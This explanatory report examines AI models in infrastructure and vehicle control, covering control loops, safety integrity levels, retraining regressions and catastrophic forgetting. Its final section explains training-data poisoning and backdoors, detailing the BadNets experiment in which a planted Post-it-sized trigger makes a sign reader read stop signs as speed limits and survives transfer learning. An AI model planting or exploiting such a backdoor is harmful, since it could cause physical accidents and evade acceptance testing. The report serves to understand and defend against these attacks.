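# Security Risks of AI in Critical Infrastructure Control: How Retraining Changes What a Model Sees

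## What changes when a trained model joins a control system?

When a car with driver assistance approaches a junction, its camera takes an image, a trained model gives the image a label such as "stop sign" or "speed limit 45", and the control software brakes or keeps going according to that label. A trained model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary control software follows rules written by an engineer. Trained models are also used in power grids, waterworks and industrial plants, where the input is more often pressure or voltage readings than photographs. In any of these settings, a model's mistake can injure people or stop a service, and an update can cause a model that has interpreted its inputs correctly for years to start misinterpreting them.

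### How a model learns to read a sign

Training starts from a training set: a large collection of images, each with a label that gives the correct answer. The model itself holds adjustable numbers, its parameters, and an image classifier often has millions of them. Given an image, the model combines the pixel values with the parameters and puts out a probability for every label on its list. A formula called the loss then measures how far that output lies from the correct label. The usual choice is

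loss = −ln(probability given to the correct label)

so a model that gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9 on a picture of a stop sign incurs a loss of about 0.11, and one that gives it 0.1 incurs about 2.3. The training program works out, for each parameter, which small change would lower the average loss, shifts all the parameters slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

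Nobody tells the model that a stop sign has eight sides. Training adjusts the parameters to use whatever mixture of colour, outline, lettering and background lowers the loss on the training images, and that mixture may include features no person would rely on. Developers therefore check the model against a validation set of labelled images that were not used to adjust the parameters. A good validation score is decent evidence that the model will work on new images similar to those in the training and validation sets, but weak evidence that it will recognise a stop sign at dusk behind a branch if neither set contains one.

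Retraining means any further change to the parameters of a deployed model, from a small update on new data to training from scratch. It uses the same procedure as the original training and computes the loss only on the images in the training set at the time.

### Where the model sits

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers, valves and signals. NIST, the US standards agency, includes transportation systems in this category in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), and describes the basic unit as a control loop. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the set point, and calculates a command. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries it out. In a closed loop, the result feeds back into the next measurement, and the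 cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also be nested so that the output of an upper loop becomes the set point of a lower one, which means a wrong value in the upper loop can pass to the lower one.

In the stop sign example, the camera is the sensor, the brakes are the actuator, and the model sits between them. The model adds a step of interpretation. An engineer can look up a pressure gauge's error on a data sheet, but no data sheet gives a sign reader's error on the particular sign ahead. Railways have a similar problem. NIST's example of rail control includes a system that stops a train before it enters a flooded or occupied section. If a model misread the track as clear, the system would not stop the train.

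Larger installations stack many control loops in layers, which engineers commonly sort with the Purdue model, from the equipment on the plant floor up to the company's office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, uses the Purdue model to list where AI already appears or could appear.

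| Purdue level | What sits there | Example of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings supply the data for training predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the small industrial computers that run a machine or process | A lightweight pre-trained model spots anomalies or balances load |
| 2: local supervision | Control-room software and operator screens for one process or line | A model looks for early signs of equipment trouble and alerts operators |
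| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that oversee a whole site and store its history | A model predicts which equipment will need maintenance |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and enterprise systems | Large language models, which generate text, help to improve workflows |

Most models at the lower levels are predictive, and most at the upper two are language models. The levels describe a refinery or a utility better than a car, where the camera, model and brakes are all part of one machine.

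### Advising, adjusting, protecting

The danger a model poses depends more on the authority its output carries than on its place in the control hierarchy. For example, a model in a car might misread a stop sign. If the model only sounds a chime on the dashboard, the driver may still see the sign and brake. If it adjusts speed within limits that other software enforces, the car arrives at the junction somewhat too fast. If the model alone decides whether the car stops, the car drives through the junction without stopping.

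An advisory model in a plant might predict generator failures. In a fictional case from CISA, the model is meant to give 30 days' warning, and the harm CISA lists for a wrong prediction is that the owner replaces equipment too early. A missed failure would presumably be worse. A person stands between the model and the machine, but that person can also fail. HSE, Britain's regulator for workplace safety, assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly on about one demand in ten, and allows one in a hundred only where the designers have taken exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training. Both figures apply only when the operator learns of the problem. If the model is supposed to raise the alarm and doesn't, the operator has nothing to respond to, and CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can miss safety-critical information for this reason.

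A model with authority to adjust a process might set a pump speed or a chemical dose, while conventional software rejects any value outside a fixed range. The range limits the harm any one setting can do, but a dose held at the wrong end of the range for a week can still cause damage. CISA distinguishes these active systems from passive ones and is cautious about them because trouble can escalate before an operator notices.

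A model has the most authority when it serves as a safety function, the separate mechanism that brings equipment to a safe state when some quantity passes a limit. The agencies say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". They are more open to using smaller predictive models, though they doubt whether AI can meet the safety standards this work requires.

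### How rarely a safety function may fail

Those standards are numerical. BOC's *Process safety SIL based systems*, a supplier's explainer, uses the example of a storage tank. The safety function has to detect when the liquid rises past a threshold, raise an alarm and shut off the flow before anything spills. The safety integrity level, or SIL, grades how reliably the system does this. The international standard IEC 61508 defines four grades, of which these are the first three.

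| Grade | Failures per demand, for functions that rarely have to act | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |

A demand is any occasion when the function has to act, and "rarely" means no more than once a year. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity* uses "sub-SIL" for functions below the first row, which cut a risk by a factor of ten or less. The grade applies to the whole system, including any person who has to act, so buying a SIL 2 model does not by itself make the system SIL 2.

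A model's accuracy on a test set is a different kind of measure from a SIL, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in this table. Suppose a car meets six stop signs an hour and its model misses one in a hundred, which many developers would call a good result. That makes 0.06 misses an hour, about 6,000 times the most lenient rate in the SIL 1 row. The comparison makes the model look worse than it is, because a car sees each sign in many successive frames and many misses would hurt nobody. It also leaves out failures in conditions that weren't tested, because the test covers only the images that someone collected, while a safety grade has to hold under all the conditions that the designers stated. Road vehicles also have their own standard, ISO 26262, with its own grades.

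Process plants usually keep their safety functions apart from everyday control. NIST describes safety systems with their own sensors, logic and valves, often independent enough that a failure in ordinary control leaves them working, although some newer designs let the two exchange data. This separation is the best news in the whole arrangement for anyone who wants to use a model in everyday control. It doesn't make the model harmless, though. For a function that rarely has to act,

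accidents per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

Suppose a process passes its limit once every ten years and the safety function fails on one demand in 200. The expected rate is then one accident in 2,000 years. If a retrained model misreads the process and pushes it past the limit once a year, the rate rises to one in 200 years, even though the safety function is unchanged. HSE asks designers to allow for this by considering how ordinary control can fail wherever its failures would place more demands on the safety function.

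The boundary between everyday control and a safety function also depends on what the owner claims. HSE treats a continuously running control system as safety-related once its owner relies on a rate of fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours to show that the risk is tolerable. The *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the standard, similarly classes a control system that carries out safety functions as safety-related. A sign-reading model with no independent safeguard is therefore hard to describe as only a driver convenience, even if it is marketed as one.

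### A written rule and a learned one

IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* explains that a PLC reads its sensors, runs a program that an engineer wrote and drives the outputs. Much of this code is written in ladder logic, a notation that grew out of relay wiring diagrams. A typical rule closes the inlet valve when a tank is more than 90 per cent full. If an engineer changes 90 to 85, the valve's behaviour changes only for levels between 85 and 90. Another engineer can find the line, read it and test the valve at both ends of that range. Large programs have rules that interact in surprising ways, but someone with enough patience can trace the interactions.

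Learned parameters offer no such line. A toy sign reader with only two parameters is enough to show the difficulty. It computes

score = a × redness + b × eight-sidedness

and reports a stop sign when the score exceeds 0.95. At first a and b both equal 1, and the reader mistakes a red advertising board for a stop sign. The developers retrain it on pictures of such boards, which lowers a to 0.8.

| Image | Redness | Eight-sidedness | Score before | Score after |
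|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.80, correct | 1.62, correct |
| Red advertising board | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00, wrong | 0.82, correct |
| Stop sign behind a branch | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.10, correct | 0.94, wrong |

The update fixed the intended fault but created a more dangerous one in an image that nobody was thinking about. Raising b to 1.1 in the same update would have kept all three readings correct. But training adjusts parameters only to reduce the loss, and with no half-hidden stop sign in the new data, nothing pushed b upwards. In a real classifier, each of millions of parameters contributes to a great many readings, and no engineer can list in advance which readings an update will alter. CISA covers the practical side of this problem under lack of explainability, which makes errors hard to diagnose and correct and the system hard to audit.

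### From a security breach to a physical accident

In this field, safety means freedom from physical harm, and security means protecting data and systems against tampering, disclosure and loss of service. Office IT staff can often treat a breach as a matter of data and money, but in operational technology (OT) a breach can also cause physical harm. Security measures can affect safety too, and NIST's guide calls any that impair it unacceptable.

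Loss of service alone can cause widespread blackouts. NIST describes a scenario in which a communications failure leaves the operators of a power network unable to monitor it, a large generating unit goes offline, and a substation loses power. The resulting imbalance leads to spreading blackouts that may affect refineries and water treatment.

Tampering with a model takes longer to cause harm. An intruder gets into the store of training images and changes some labels. No alarm sounds, because no equipment has done anything unusual. Weeks later, the developers retrain the model on the altered data and send the new parameters to the vehicles. The security failure on the server then leads to a safety failure at a junction, when a car misclassifies a stop sign and doesn't brake. According to CISA, manipulation of AI data, models or deployment software can produce wrong outcomes or bypass functional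 safety measures.

A model also gives an intruder more places to attack. To alter a conventional pump controller, an intruder generally has to reach the controller or the engineering station that programs it. If a plant retrains a model on its own records, an intruder may be able to alter the model with only write access to those records. CISA adds that gathering operational data in one place is itself a risk, because an attacker who reads it can plan a more precise attack on the equipment.

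### Three ways for a reading to go wrong

A model that used to read road signs correctly can fail because someone has altered its input. An attacker might put stickers on a stop sign, chosen to make the model misread it while a human driver still recognizes it. Specialists call this an adversarial input, and it requires no access to the model's training data or parameters.

A trained model can also fail through drift, a loss of accuracy that occurs when the world no longer resembles the training data. For example, a highway authority may introduce a new sign design, or a factory may change its process. The model's inputs then change while its parameters stay the same.

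The model itself can also change. After retraining, it may mislabel a sign it used to label correctly, even though the sign and the camera are the same. This is the main subject of this report, and it is closely tied to drift because retraining is the standard remedy for drift. CISA advises owners to keep refining their models with new operational data. But OT equipment commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years, and NIST expects both vendor and user to test each software update thoroughly, with outages planned days or weeks ahead. Regular retraining therefore brings frequent changes to a system whose safeguards were developed for infrequent changes.

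Each retraining can go wrong by accident, as with the toy reader and the branch, or through data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves as they want, sometimes only when a mark they chose appears in the image. The driver at the junction cannot tell which has happened.

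## How can retraining make a model misread a stop sign by accident?

An update can make a model misread a stop sign without anyone tampering with it. The toy sign reader stopped recognizing a half-hidden stop sign after a correction to how it read an advertising board. A real sign reader can fail in the same way if the new data has gaps, labels change, the mix of classes shifts, or the model is trained on its own mistakes.

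### One step on one billboard

A slightly fuller version of the toy reader shows where the numbers come from. It is a logistic regression, about the simplest model that trains the way a large one does, and it computes

stop score = 2 × red + 2 × octagon − 2.5

The model classifies a sign as a stop sign when its score is above zero. It turns a score s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so a score of zero gives a probability of one half. A clean stop sign has a value of 1 for both red and octagon, and it scores 1.5. A stop sign half hidden by a branch still has a value of 1 for red but only 0.4 for octagon, so it scores 0.3, which is just enough to be classified as a stop sign.

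Now the developers add a picture of a red billboard (red 1, octagon 0) labelled "not a stop sign". It scores −0.5, so the model already reads it correctly. Training changes the parameters anyway, because the model still gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.378 and the loss would be lower if that were zero. For this kind of model the step is

change in a parameter = −step size × (probability − correct answer) × that parameter's input

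The correct answer is 0, and the step size is 1. The red input is 1, so the red weight falls by 0.378. The constant's input is always 1, so it also falls by 0.378. The octagon input is 0, so its weight stays at 2.

| Image | Score before | Score after | Reading after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 1.50 | 0.74 | Stop sign |
| Half-hidden stop sign | 0.30 | −0.46 | Missed |
| Red billboard | −0.50 | −1.26 | Not a stop sign |

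Neither stop sign was in the update, but both scores fell by about 0.76 because both signs are fully red. Only the clean sign's score stayed high enough for the model to still read it as a stop sign. Real training uses a step size far smaller than 1, and a real classifier can rely on many more features. But a real update also takes thousands of steps, so small changes can add up.

### Forgetting what the new data leave out

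If the developers keep training on billboards alone, each further step pushes the model in the same direction. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the general problem, catastrophic forgetting, as the loss of previously acquired knowledge after a model learns new information. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen wrote about the problem as "catastrophic interference" in networks that learned one task after another, and Roger Ratcliff studied forgetting in network models of memory a year later.

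Davalas, Michail and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment closest to the stop sign case in *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications*. They labelled Belgian traffic signs by what a driver should do: stop, slow down or keep speed. They trained a small network on about 1,400 clean images, then gave it a stream of 22,400 more, some with distorted brightness or colour. At the start of the stream, the network correctly classified 95.3 per cent of held-out original images and 71.3 per cent of images like those in the stream. When it trained only on the new images, its accuracy over the course of the stream averaged 81.2 per cent on the original images and 61.9 per cent on the stream images.

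So the model got worse even at the kind of image it was training on, which forgetting doesn't readily explain. Label errors and shifts in the mix of classes may have contributed, since the simulated driver who supplied the labels was right only 95 per cent of the time and the mix kept changing. The experiment is good evidence that naive retraining can do damage, but much weaker evidence of what caused it. The results also don't include a separate figure for stop signs.

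Forgetting can be much more severe. In *CL3DOD*, Khan, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to find objects in laser scans of the road. After learning cars, trailers and construction vehicles, it scored 46.3 out of 100 on them, on a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Further training on buses, trucks and pedestrians cut that score to 8.2, and a third round on motorcycles, bicycles and other objects cut it to zero. *H2C* (2025) found a slower decline in a model that predicts where other road users will go. The model's miss rate on the first driving scenario it learned rose from 21.6 per cent to 28.5 per cent after it learned a second, and to 50.4 per cent after a third.

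Retraining doesn't always make a model worse on old images. When Davalas and colleagues ran their comparison on photographs of infected and uninfected blood cells, training on new images alone slightly improved accuracy on the old ones, which they attributed to the simplicity of the task. The effect also depends on the content of the new data. In *ContinualDrive*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) updated driving planners on seven batches of driving logs, one after another. These models choose a car's path once other software has identified the objects around it. For one planner, a single batch caused most of the damage wherever it came in the order. When it came last, one version of the planner had a driving score of 0.32, against 0.82 for the planner in service. Training on another batch afterwards largely reversed the damage.

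Rare cases seem especially likely to be misread after transfer learning, which builds a model for a new task by retraining part, or sometimes all, of a model made for another. In *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 unusual road scenes and scored how many of the important objects a model mentioned. A general-purpose image and language model scored 55.2. A driving model that other developers had built from it scored 41.3, and in some scenes it overlooked kerbs and rocks that the original had recognised. Another AI model did the scoring, so the scores call for some caution, but the ranking hardly changed when Mao and colleagues used other judges. A stop sign behind a branch is more like those rare objects than like the unobstructed signs that make up most training examples.

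### Labels that change or go missing

People have to decide what counts as a stop sign, and those decisions change. Roboflow (2020), a company that sells tools for managing image data, reported on a talk by Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla. His examples of stop signs included signs behind other objects, signs with written exceptions, signs on school buses and swinging gates, and signs held by road workers. He told the audience that "your labeling instructions are changing all the time".

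Suppose the old labelling instructions count a folded sign on the side of a school bus as a stop sign and the new ones don't. If the training set keeps labels made under both, two nearly identical images have opposite labels. Their combined loss is −ln(p) − ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to "stop sign", and it is lowest at p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the model's score for these images, the log-odds of p, towards zero, where the decision flips. The scores of similar-looking signs move with it.

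A missing label does more harm than a disputed one. Khan and colleagues gave their detector labels only for the new objects in each round, so an unlabelled car in a scan counted as background, and training penalised the detector for finding it. This helps to explain why the scores in that experiment fell to zero, and the limited labelling was as much a cause as the network. The same could happen with road signs if a team added temporary roadworks signs and, to save money, had annotators mark only those. Training would then teach the model to treat every stop sign in the same photographs as background.

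The mix of classes can also shift while every label stays correct. A classifier's score combines what the image looks like with how common each class was in training. If stop signs fall from 5 to 2 per cent of the training set and nothing else changes, the constant in a logistic regression trained to completion falls by

ln[(0.05 / 0.95) ÷ (0.02 / 0.98)] ≈ 0.95

In the original toy reader, that lowers the clean sign's score from 1.5 to 0.55 and the half-hidden sign's from 0.3 to −0.65. The new constant would be right if stop signs had become rarer and every kind of error were equally serious. But if the extra data came from a month of motorway driving, stop signs probably haven't become rarer, and missing one is usually worse than braking for a billboard.

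### A model that trains on its own readings

A fleet of cars collects more images than people can label. Tesla's cars were sending back millions a day in 2020, according to Roboflow. It takes less human work to have a model choose the images, label them, or both. *AdaptAV* (2026) describes a system that uses a larger model in the cloud to flag poor decisions by the smaller model in the car, then retrains the smaller model on the flagged data.

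A model's mistakes can become training data for its next update. After the billboard update, the toy reader scores the half-hidden sign at −0.46 and would label it "not a stop sign". One more training step on that label lowers the half-hidden sign's score to −1.29 and the clean sign's from 0.74 to −0.19, so the reader now misses a stop sign in full view. A real training set would include thousands of correctly labelled clean signs to prevent this, but it might include very few half-hidden ones.

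The way cars choose images to upload can cause a less noticeable version of the same loop. If they upload only images the model is unsure about, they never send back images of a sign it confidently misses, so retraining can't correct the error. A larger model in the cloud weakens both loops, provided that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the small model.

Self-labelling can work when someone filters the labels. Khan and colleagues let the old detector label the old kinds of object, kept only its confident detections, and threw out any that overlapped a human label. With this and two other safeguards, the score on the first group of objects fell from 46.3 to 45.9 and then 43.9 over two rounds, rather than dropping to zero. The score fell further on the easy cases of a second dataset, KITTI, from 79.0 to 66.2.

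*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes forgetting, where new data interfere with old knowledge, from model collapse, where models that generate text or images get worse by training on their own output. A sign reader produces labels rather than text or images, so findings about collapse apply to it only loosely.

### Counting the readings that flip

Overall accuracy can rise while any of this is going on. A negative flip is an input that the old model read correctly and the new model reads wrongly. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, measured such flips as a share of all N test images:

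negative flip rate = (1/N) × number of images where the old model is right and the new model is wrong

An invented test set has 10,000 road images, 500 of which show stop signs. The old model makes 300 errors. The update fixes 250 of them and adds 150 new ones, leaving 200, so accuracy rises from 97 to 98 per cent. The negative flip rate is 150 / 10,000, or 1.5 per cent. Even at this seemingly tolerable rate, the number of misread stop signs could rise from 5 to 65 if 60 of the new errors are stop signs and the 5 that the old model missed are still wrong.

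| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all 10,000 images | 300 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 97% | 98% |
| Missed stop signs out of 500 | 5 | 65 |
| Stop-sign recall (share of stop signs found) | 99% | 87% |

Among stop signs, the negative flip rate is 12 per cent. The average improved only because errors on the other 9,500 images fell from 295 to 135.

Yan and colleagues showed that negative flips can happen without new data. They trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The error rates were nearly equal, at 30.24 and 30.29 per cent, yet 6.44 per cent of the images were ones that the first network got right and the second got wrong. Training starts from random parameters, and different starting parameters lead to networks that have similar error rates but misclassify different pictures. Starting from the old model's parameters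 helped only a little. When the researchers doubled the number of images per class, the negative flip rate was 3.98 per cent for a network trained from scratch and 3.28 per cent for one trained from the old parameters.

Adding new classes makes negative flips more common. Going from 500 to 1,000 classes produced a negative flip rate of 8.05 per cent on the original 500. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) attribute this to smaller margins, where the margin is the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest score among the others. More classes have to share the same space, so the margins shrink and a small shift is enough to change an answer. Retraining a model to recognise twenty new road signs can therefore make it more likely to misread the old stop sign.

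Retraining can also make a driving planner fail scenarios it used to pass. Li and colleagues compared each of 12 updated versions of one planner, PlanTF, with the original on 56 simulated scenarios. Across these comparisons, 146 results changed from pass to fail and only 56 from fail to pass. An average pass rate can hide such changes. On scenarios from batches that PlanTF had already learned, later updates turned 116 passes into failures and 117 failures into passes, so the overall pass rate barely moved. The PlanTF they tested was a research model that had never driven a real car, and repeated training runs gave different results on some scenarios by chance.

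Yan and colleagues found that the images that flipped tended to have high uncertainty, but so did many that didn't. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports a similar result for six language model updates. The old model's low confidence didn't fully explain the flips, and no single signal predicted them best in every case. Rechecking only the signs on which the old model had low confidence would therefore miss some of the new errors.

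### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy is replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training data. Here it preserves the old case, but the model learns less about the new one. When the half-hidden sign, correctly labelled, is in the same training step as the billboard and the two losses are added, the sign's score rises from 0.30 to 0.46. The billboard's score moves slightly the wrong way, from −0.50 to −0.40, whereas training on the billboard alone lowered it to −1.26.

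Davalas and colleagues found the same trade-off with traffic signs. Replay with a random choice of new images kept accuracy on the originals at 95.8 per cent, but accuracy on the stream stayed at 70.4, no better than before training. The system did better when it picked images on which the model had low confidence, had an expert label them and added images from other vehicles, reaching 95.9 per cent on the originals and 78.6 on the stream. But replay does not guarantee good results. When the system instead picked images on which the model and driver disagreed, with the same expert labelling and extra images, accuracy was 83.4 per cent on the originals and 65.9 on the stream. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. With replay, a detector of abnormal vehicle behaviour improved from 0.52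 to about 0.65 on new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on old data, where 1 is the maximum score.

Replay also requires storage, as *Detection of Autonomous Shuttles in Urban Traffic Images Using Adaptive Residual Context* (2026) points out, and drivers may have to consent to a company keeping their images. It protects only what someone stored. Li and colleagues kept 512 examples from each batch, which required 19 per cent more training. Replay prevented the planner's collapse when the damaging batch came last, but not when it came first, because the store was still empty.

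A penalty on changed parameters needs no old images at the time of the update. James Kirkpatrick and colleagues made this approach well known in 2017. In general form, the training program minimises

loss on new data + λ × sum of [importance × (new value − old value)²]

where the importance of a parameter reflects how much the old readings depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A very large λ freezes the important parameters. In the toy reader that means the red weight and the constant, and the reader then learns nothing at all from the billboard, because the only parameter still free to move has an input of zero.

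Khan and colleagues measured the drawbacks of freezing a detector's old parts. The frozen detector's score on the first group of objects stayed at 46.1, but it reached only 22.0 on the second group, compared with 58.5 under unrestricted training. In the third round, even the frozen detector's score on the first group fell to 15.5.

Changing few parameters doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour either. Mao and colleagues tried LoRA, a common method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. One model's score for noticing rare objects fell from 36.8 to 23.8, compared with 23.6 after full retraining, and the LoRA version was much worse at answering questions about traffic. With their own design, which switches between several add-ons depending on the scene, the score fell only to 29.0, and the model answered the traffic questions better than after full retraining.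 In Li and colleagues' worst batch, small add-ons caused nearly twice as much collateral damage as full retraining.

In distillation, the training program runs the old and new models on the same images and penalises the new one for departing from the old one's output. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that this helps preserve a detector's ability to locate objects. Plain distillation also copies the old model's mistakes, so Yan and colleagues gave six times as much weight to images that the old model had read correctly, a method they call focal distillation. They compared it with making both the old and the new model an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged.

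| Method | Flips, same data | Error, same data | Flips, classes doubled | Error on old classes, classes doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 6.44% | 30.29% | 8.05% | 23.65% |
| Focal distillation | 2.35% | 30.47% | 7.37% | 25.11% |
| Ensemble | 1.70% | 25.98% | 6.72% | 21.98% |

Focal distillation looks excellent in the easy case but barely helps in the one that matters more for road signs, where it also raises the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points. Weighting the old model's correct answers too heavily backfired, with 6.94 per cent flips at 21 times the normal weight. The ensemble did best, but it used 16 networks in the first comparison, which is a lot of computation for a car. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) offers an alternative in which the parameters of several new models are averaged into one. This reduced flips as much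 as an ensemble did, and the averaged model needs no extra computation when it runs, although the developers still have to train all the models.

To counter the shrinking margins, Ricci and colleagues add a fixed bonus to the score of every new class during training, so the old classes must outscore them by a wider margin. They remove the bonus before use. Because this leaves the new classes undertrained, they also distil from a second model trained on everything, which must itself be trained first. On ImageNet, negative flips fell from 9.15 to about 6 per cent. In one version, the error on old classes fell from 28.4 to 24.7 per cent while the overall error hardly changed, so the error on new classes rose.

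Stabilising the sign reader may not be enough if other learned software depends on it. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2026) describes driving systems where a policy model, trained on the internal outputs of an image model, stops working properly once developers update the image model. The usual fix is to retrain the policy model too, which may cause further regressions.

Training on all the old and new data together every time is the most demanding option. It gave Khan and colleagues the best scores after the second round, 50.1 on old objects and 69.8 on new ones. It removes forgetting, since nothing is left out, but it can't remove negative flips, because Yan and colleagues found a negative flip rate of 6.44 per cent even with identical data. It also doesn't ensure an improvement. When Li and colleagues trained their planners on all seven batches at once, they recovered much of the loss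 from batch-by-batch training, but neither planner beat the overall driving score of the version already in service.

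## How can someone plant a misreading through training?

Someone can make cars miss a stop sign by tampering with the model's training, without access to the cars themselves. Training lowers the loss on whatever images and labels the training set contains, and nothing in the procedure separates correct labels from planted ones. A person who can change the training data, or the parameters training produces, can therefore plant a misreading of their choice, which the developers then install with their next update.

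### Who could tamper

| Who | What they can change | What they don't control |
|---|---|---|
| A data supplier, such as a labelling contractor | Some of the images, labels or both | The training procedure and the rest of the data |
| An outside firm hired to train the model | Data, training settings and parameters | The customer's acceptance test |
| Someone who publishes a model in a public repository | The base model that others download and retrain | The customer's own data and retraining |
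| An insider with access to the update process | Potentially the data, the parameters and the tests | Checks that colleagues run independently |

An intruder who breaks into the systems of any of these people gains the same powers.

The outside firm has the most freedom, and Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made it their main case. A customer specifies the design of the network, sends it off for training and gets back a set of parameters. The customer accepts them if

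accuracy on the customer's own validation images ≥ agreed minimum

The attacker never sees those validation images, but this is a weak safeguard because the attacker, like the customer, wants the model to do well on ordinary images.

### A rule that ordinary images never test

Some poisoning only makes a model worse. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes an attack that greatly reduces a sign reader's accuracy by altering its training images. The changes can be too faint for people to see. The attack fails if the model also trains on clean images. Even when it works, a developer who tests the finished model on clean images should notice the drop in accuracy.

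A backdoor is harder to catch because it can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. The model misbehaves only when the attacker's chosen mark, the trigger, is in the image. The toy sign reader can show why testing misses it. Suppose the reader has a third input, which is 1 when there is a yellow square on the sign and 0 otherwise, and someone has given that input a weight of −3:

stop score = 2 × red + 2 × octagon − 3 × yellow square − 2.5

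| Image | Honest reader | Tampered reader | Tampered reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop sign | 1.50 | 1.50 | Stop sign |
| Half-hidden stop sign | 0.30 | 0.30 | Stop sign |
| Red billboard | −0.50 | −0.50 | Not a stop sign |
| Stop sign with a yellow square | 1.50 | −1.50 | Missed |

In the first three rows, the new input is zero, so its weight has no effect. The tampered reader would match the untampered one on a million test images if none of them had a yellow square.

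Training can set that weight without anyone adjusting it by hand. Suppose the training set contains ordinary stop signs with correct labels and stop signs with yellow squares labelled as something else. Only the square separates the two groups. Lowering the weights for red or octagon would raise the loss on the ordinary signs, but lowering the weight for the square would not, so training lowers the square's weight.

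### A Post-it note on a stop sign

Gu and colleagues first tried the idea on handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in a corner that is otherwise always dark. With the single pixel, they made a network read one digit as another for all 90 possible pairs. Its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above a normally trained network's, and sometimes slightly below it. On digits with the trigger, it gave the attacker's chosen answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

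The researchers then tested the attack on road signs, using 8,612 US images and a detector that finds signs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They tried three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They added the trigger to stop signs in the training data and labelled those signs as speed limits.

| Accuracy (%) | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
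|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limits | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean images | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

A customer who checked only average accuracy would probably accept all three tampered models. But the bomb version's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, so a customer who set a minimum for each kind of sign, and knew what an untampered model could reach, would have had a reason to reject it.

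The table doesn't show how an honestly trained model handles a stop sign with a sticker on it, but a second experiment includes a similar comparison. Gu and colleagues trained a model to give a random wrong label to any image containing the yellow square. The square by itself lowered the honestly trained model's average accuracy from 90.0 to 82.0 per cent. The tampered model scored 86.4 per cent on clean images and 1.3 per cent on triggered ones, so the backdoor caused almost all of the lost accuracy on triggered images.

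They also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The tampered model labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence. This shows that a physical version of a trigger can work even when software added the trigger to the training images, but one photograph isn't enough to tell how often it would work from a moving car. The note was ordinary stationery, whereas an adversarial sticker needs a pattern designed to fool a model that hasn't been tampered with.

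### Why retraining on Swedish signs left the backdoor in place

Retraining can make a model forget what it learned before, so it might also remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues tested this with transfer learning. They took a backdoored model trained on US traffic signs and retrained it on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting developer might.

The backdoor survived because retraining did not change the parts of the network that detected the trigger. The early layers of an image network detect features such as edges and patches of colour, and the last layers turn those features into a label. Transfer learning commonly keeps the early layers and retrains only the last few, since edges and colours look much the same in Sweden as in the United States. In the US model, Gu and colleagues had found three groups of units at the end of the early layers that became active only when the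 trigger was present. The Swedish model kept those units, and they still responded to the trigger.

| Swedish model built from | Clean signs (%) | Signs with trigger (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US model | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Tampered US model | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Tampered model, trigger signal strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Tampered model, trigger signal strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

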